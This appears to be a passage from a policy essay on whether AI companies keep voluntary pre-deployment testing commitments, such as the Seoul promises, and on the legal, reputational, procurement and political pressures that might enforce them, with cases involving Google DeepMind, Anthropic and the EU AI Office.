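No authority could rule on the allegation that Google DeepMind broke its Seoul promises with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in March 2025, and UK AISI received it only afterwards. That August, 60 British parliamentarians made the allegation in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They objected that the company had published safety information weeks after the release. They asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their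 work.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that third parties had tested the model. This was a reasonable defence, because the Seoul wording is loose and a late test by UK AISI does not break any of the promises about outsiders outright. The parliamentarians had a better argument about purpose, since assessing risks before deployment achieves little if the evidence arrives when millions of people are already using the model. An arbitrator might have resolved this by asking Google which third parties had tested the model before March, and for how long. The Seoul Commitments provide for no arbitrator, so the formal process ended with Google's general assurance.

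The same conduct would be riskier today because Google has signed the EU Code. The AI Office could use Article 91 to ask the questions in the parliamentarians' letter, and a one-sentence answer from Google would not be enough.

Compliance with another Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, is easier to measure. METR lists six of the 20 Seoul companies (30%) as having no published framework, although four of the 20 joined only in the month of the deadline. The number of published frameworks is weak evidence of outside testing, since a company can publish one without giving outsiders access to its models, or commission good tests without publishing one. Still, publishing a document is among the easiest commitments to keep. If nearly a third of the companies failed to do so without formal consequence, there is little reason to assume better compliance with promises that are more demanding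 and harder to check.

### Whether only legal penalties matter

Companies' record on the Seoul commitments supports the view that they keep promises reliably only when breaking them has legal consequences. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI broke no rule, and it also supports this view.

But the threat of fines cannot explain testing done before the EU Code and the two state laws existed. METR's published work with Anthropic and OpenAI goes beyond what the state laws require. Developers may have wanted expert help, credibility with customers or influence over future regulation.

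Reputational pressure is strongest when outsiders can see a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew criticism because journalists noticed that a document was missing. Outsiders can't easily see when an evaluator had too little time or when a promised test for one risk never took place. A company that markets itself as careful about safety also has more to lose from bad publicity than one that doesn't.

Reputation can also make small legal penalties more effective. Paying $1 million to California would barely affect Alder, but a court finding that it had lied about safety testing could drive away customers, and competitors could cite the finding for years. This effect depends on the attorney general bringing a case, which turns a campaign group's complaint into an official finding.

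A government that buys AI services could also make outside testing legally binding on a supplier by requiring it in the contract. Britain has limited its use of procurement as leverage over Google DeepMind. Their memorandum keeps the company's cooperation out of procurement decisions, so the ministry cannot use contracts to reward the company for giving UK AISI better access.

Direct government pressure can be very effective. In September 2026, a White House request was enough to interrupt British access to new models, without a fine or a court order. But that request reduced outside testing, which shows the weakness of relying on pressure. Officials can use informal influence for whatever they currently consider important, and a company has no text to appeal to that limits them. The influence may not be entirely informal, since the June export controls had shown that the administration had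 legal powers to fall back on.

The EU approach also depends on persuasion more than its maximum fine suggests. The AI Office prefers dialogue, gives companies that sign the Code more trust and can accept negotiated commitments instead of imposing a penalty. But in the EU, a company that refuses to talk knows the Commission can use its legal powers. Because the EU relies on persuasion, the power to demand truthful information is at least as valuable for outside testing as the power to punish a missing test. Customers, journalists and other governments can apply pressure of their own when they have accurate information about who tested a model, for how long and with what access.
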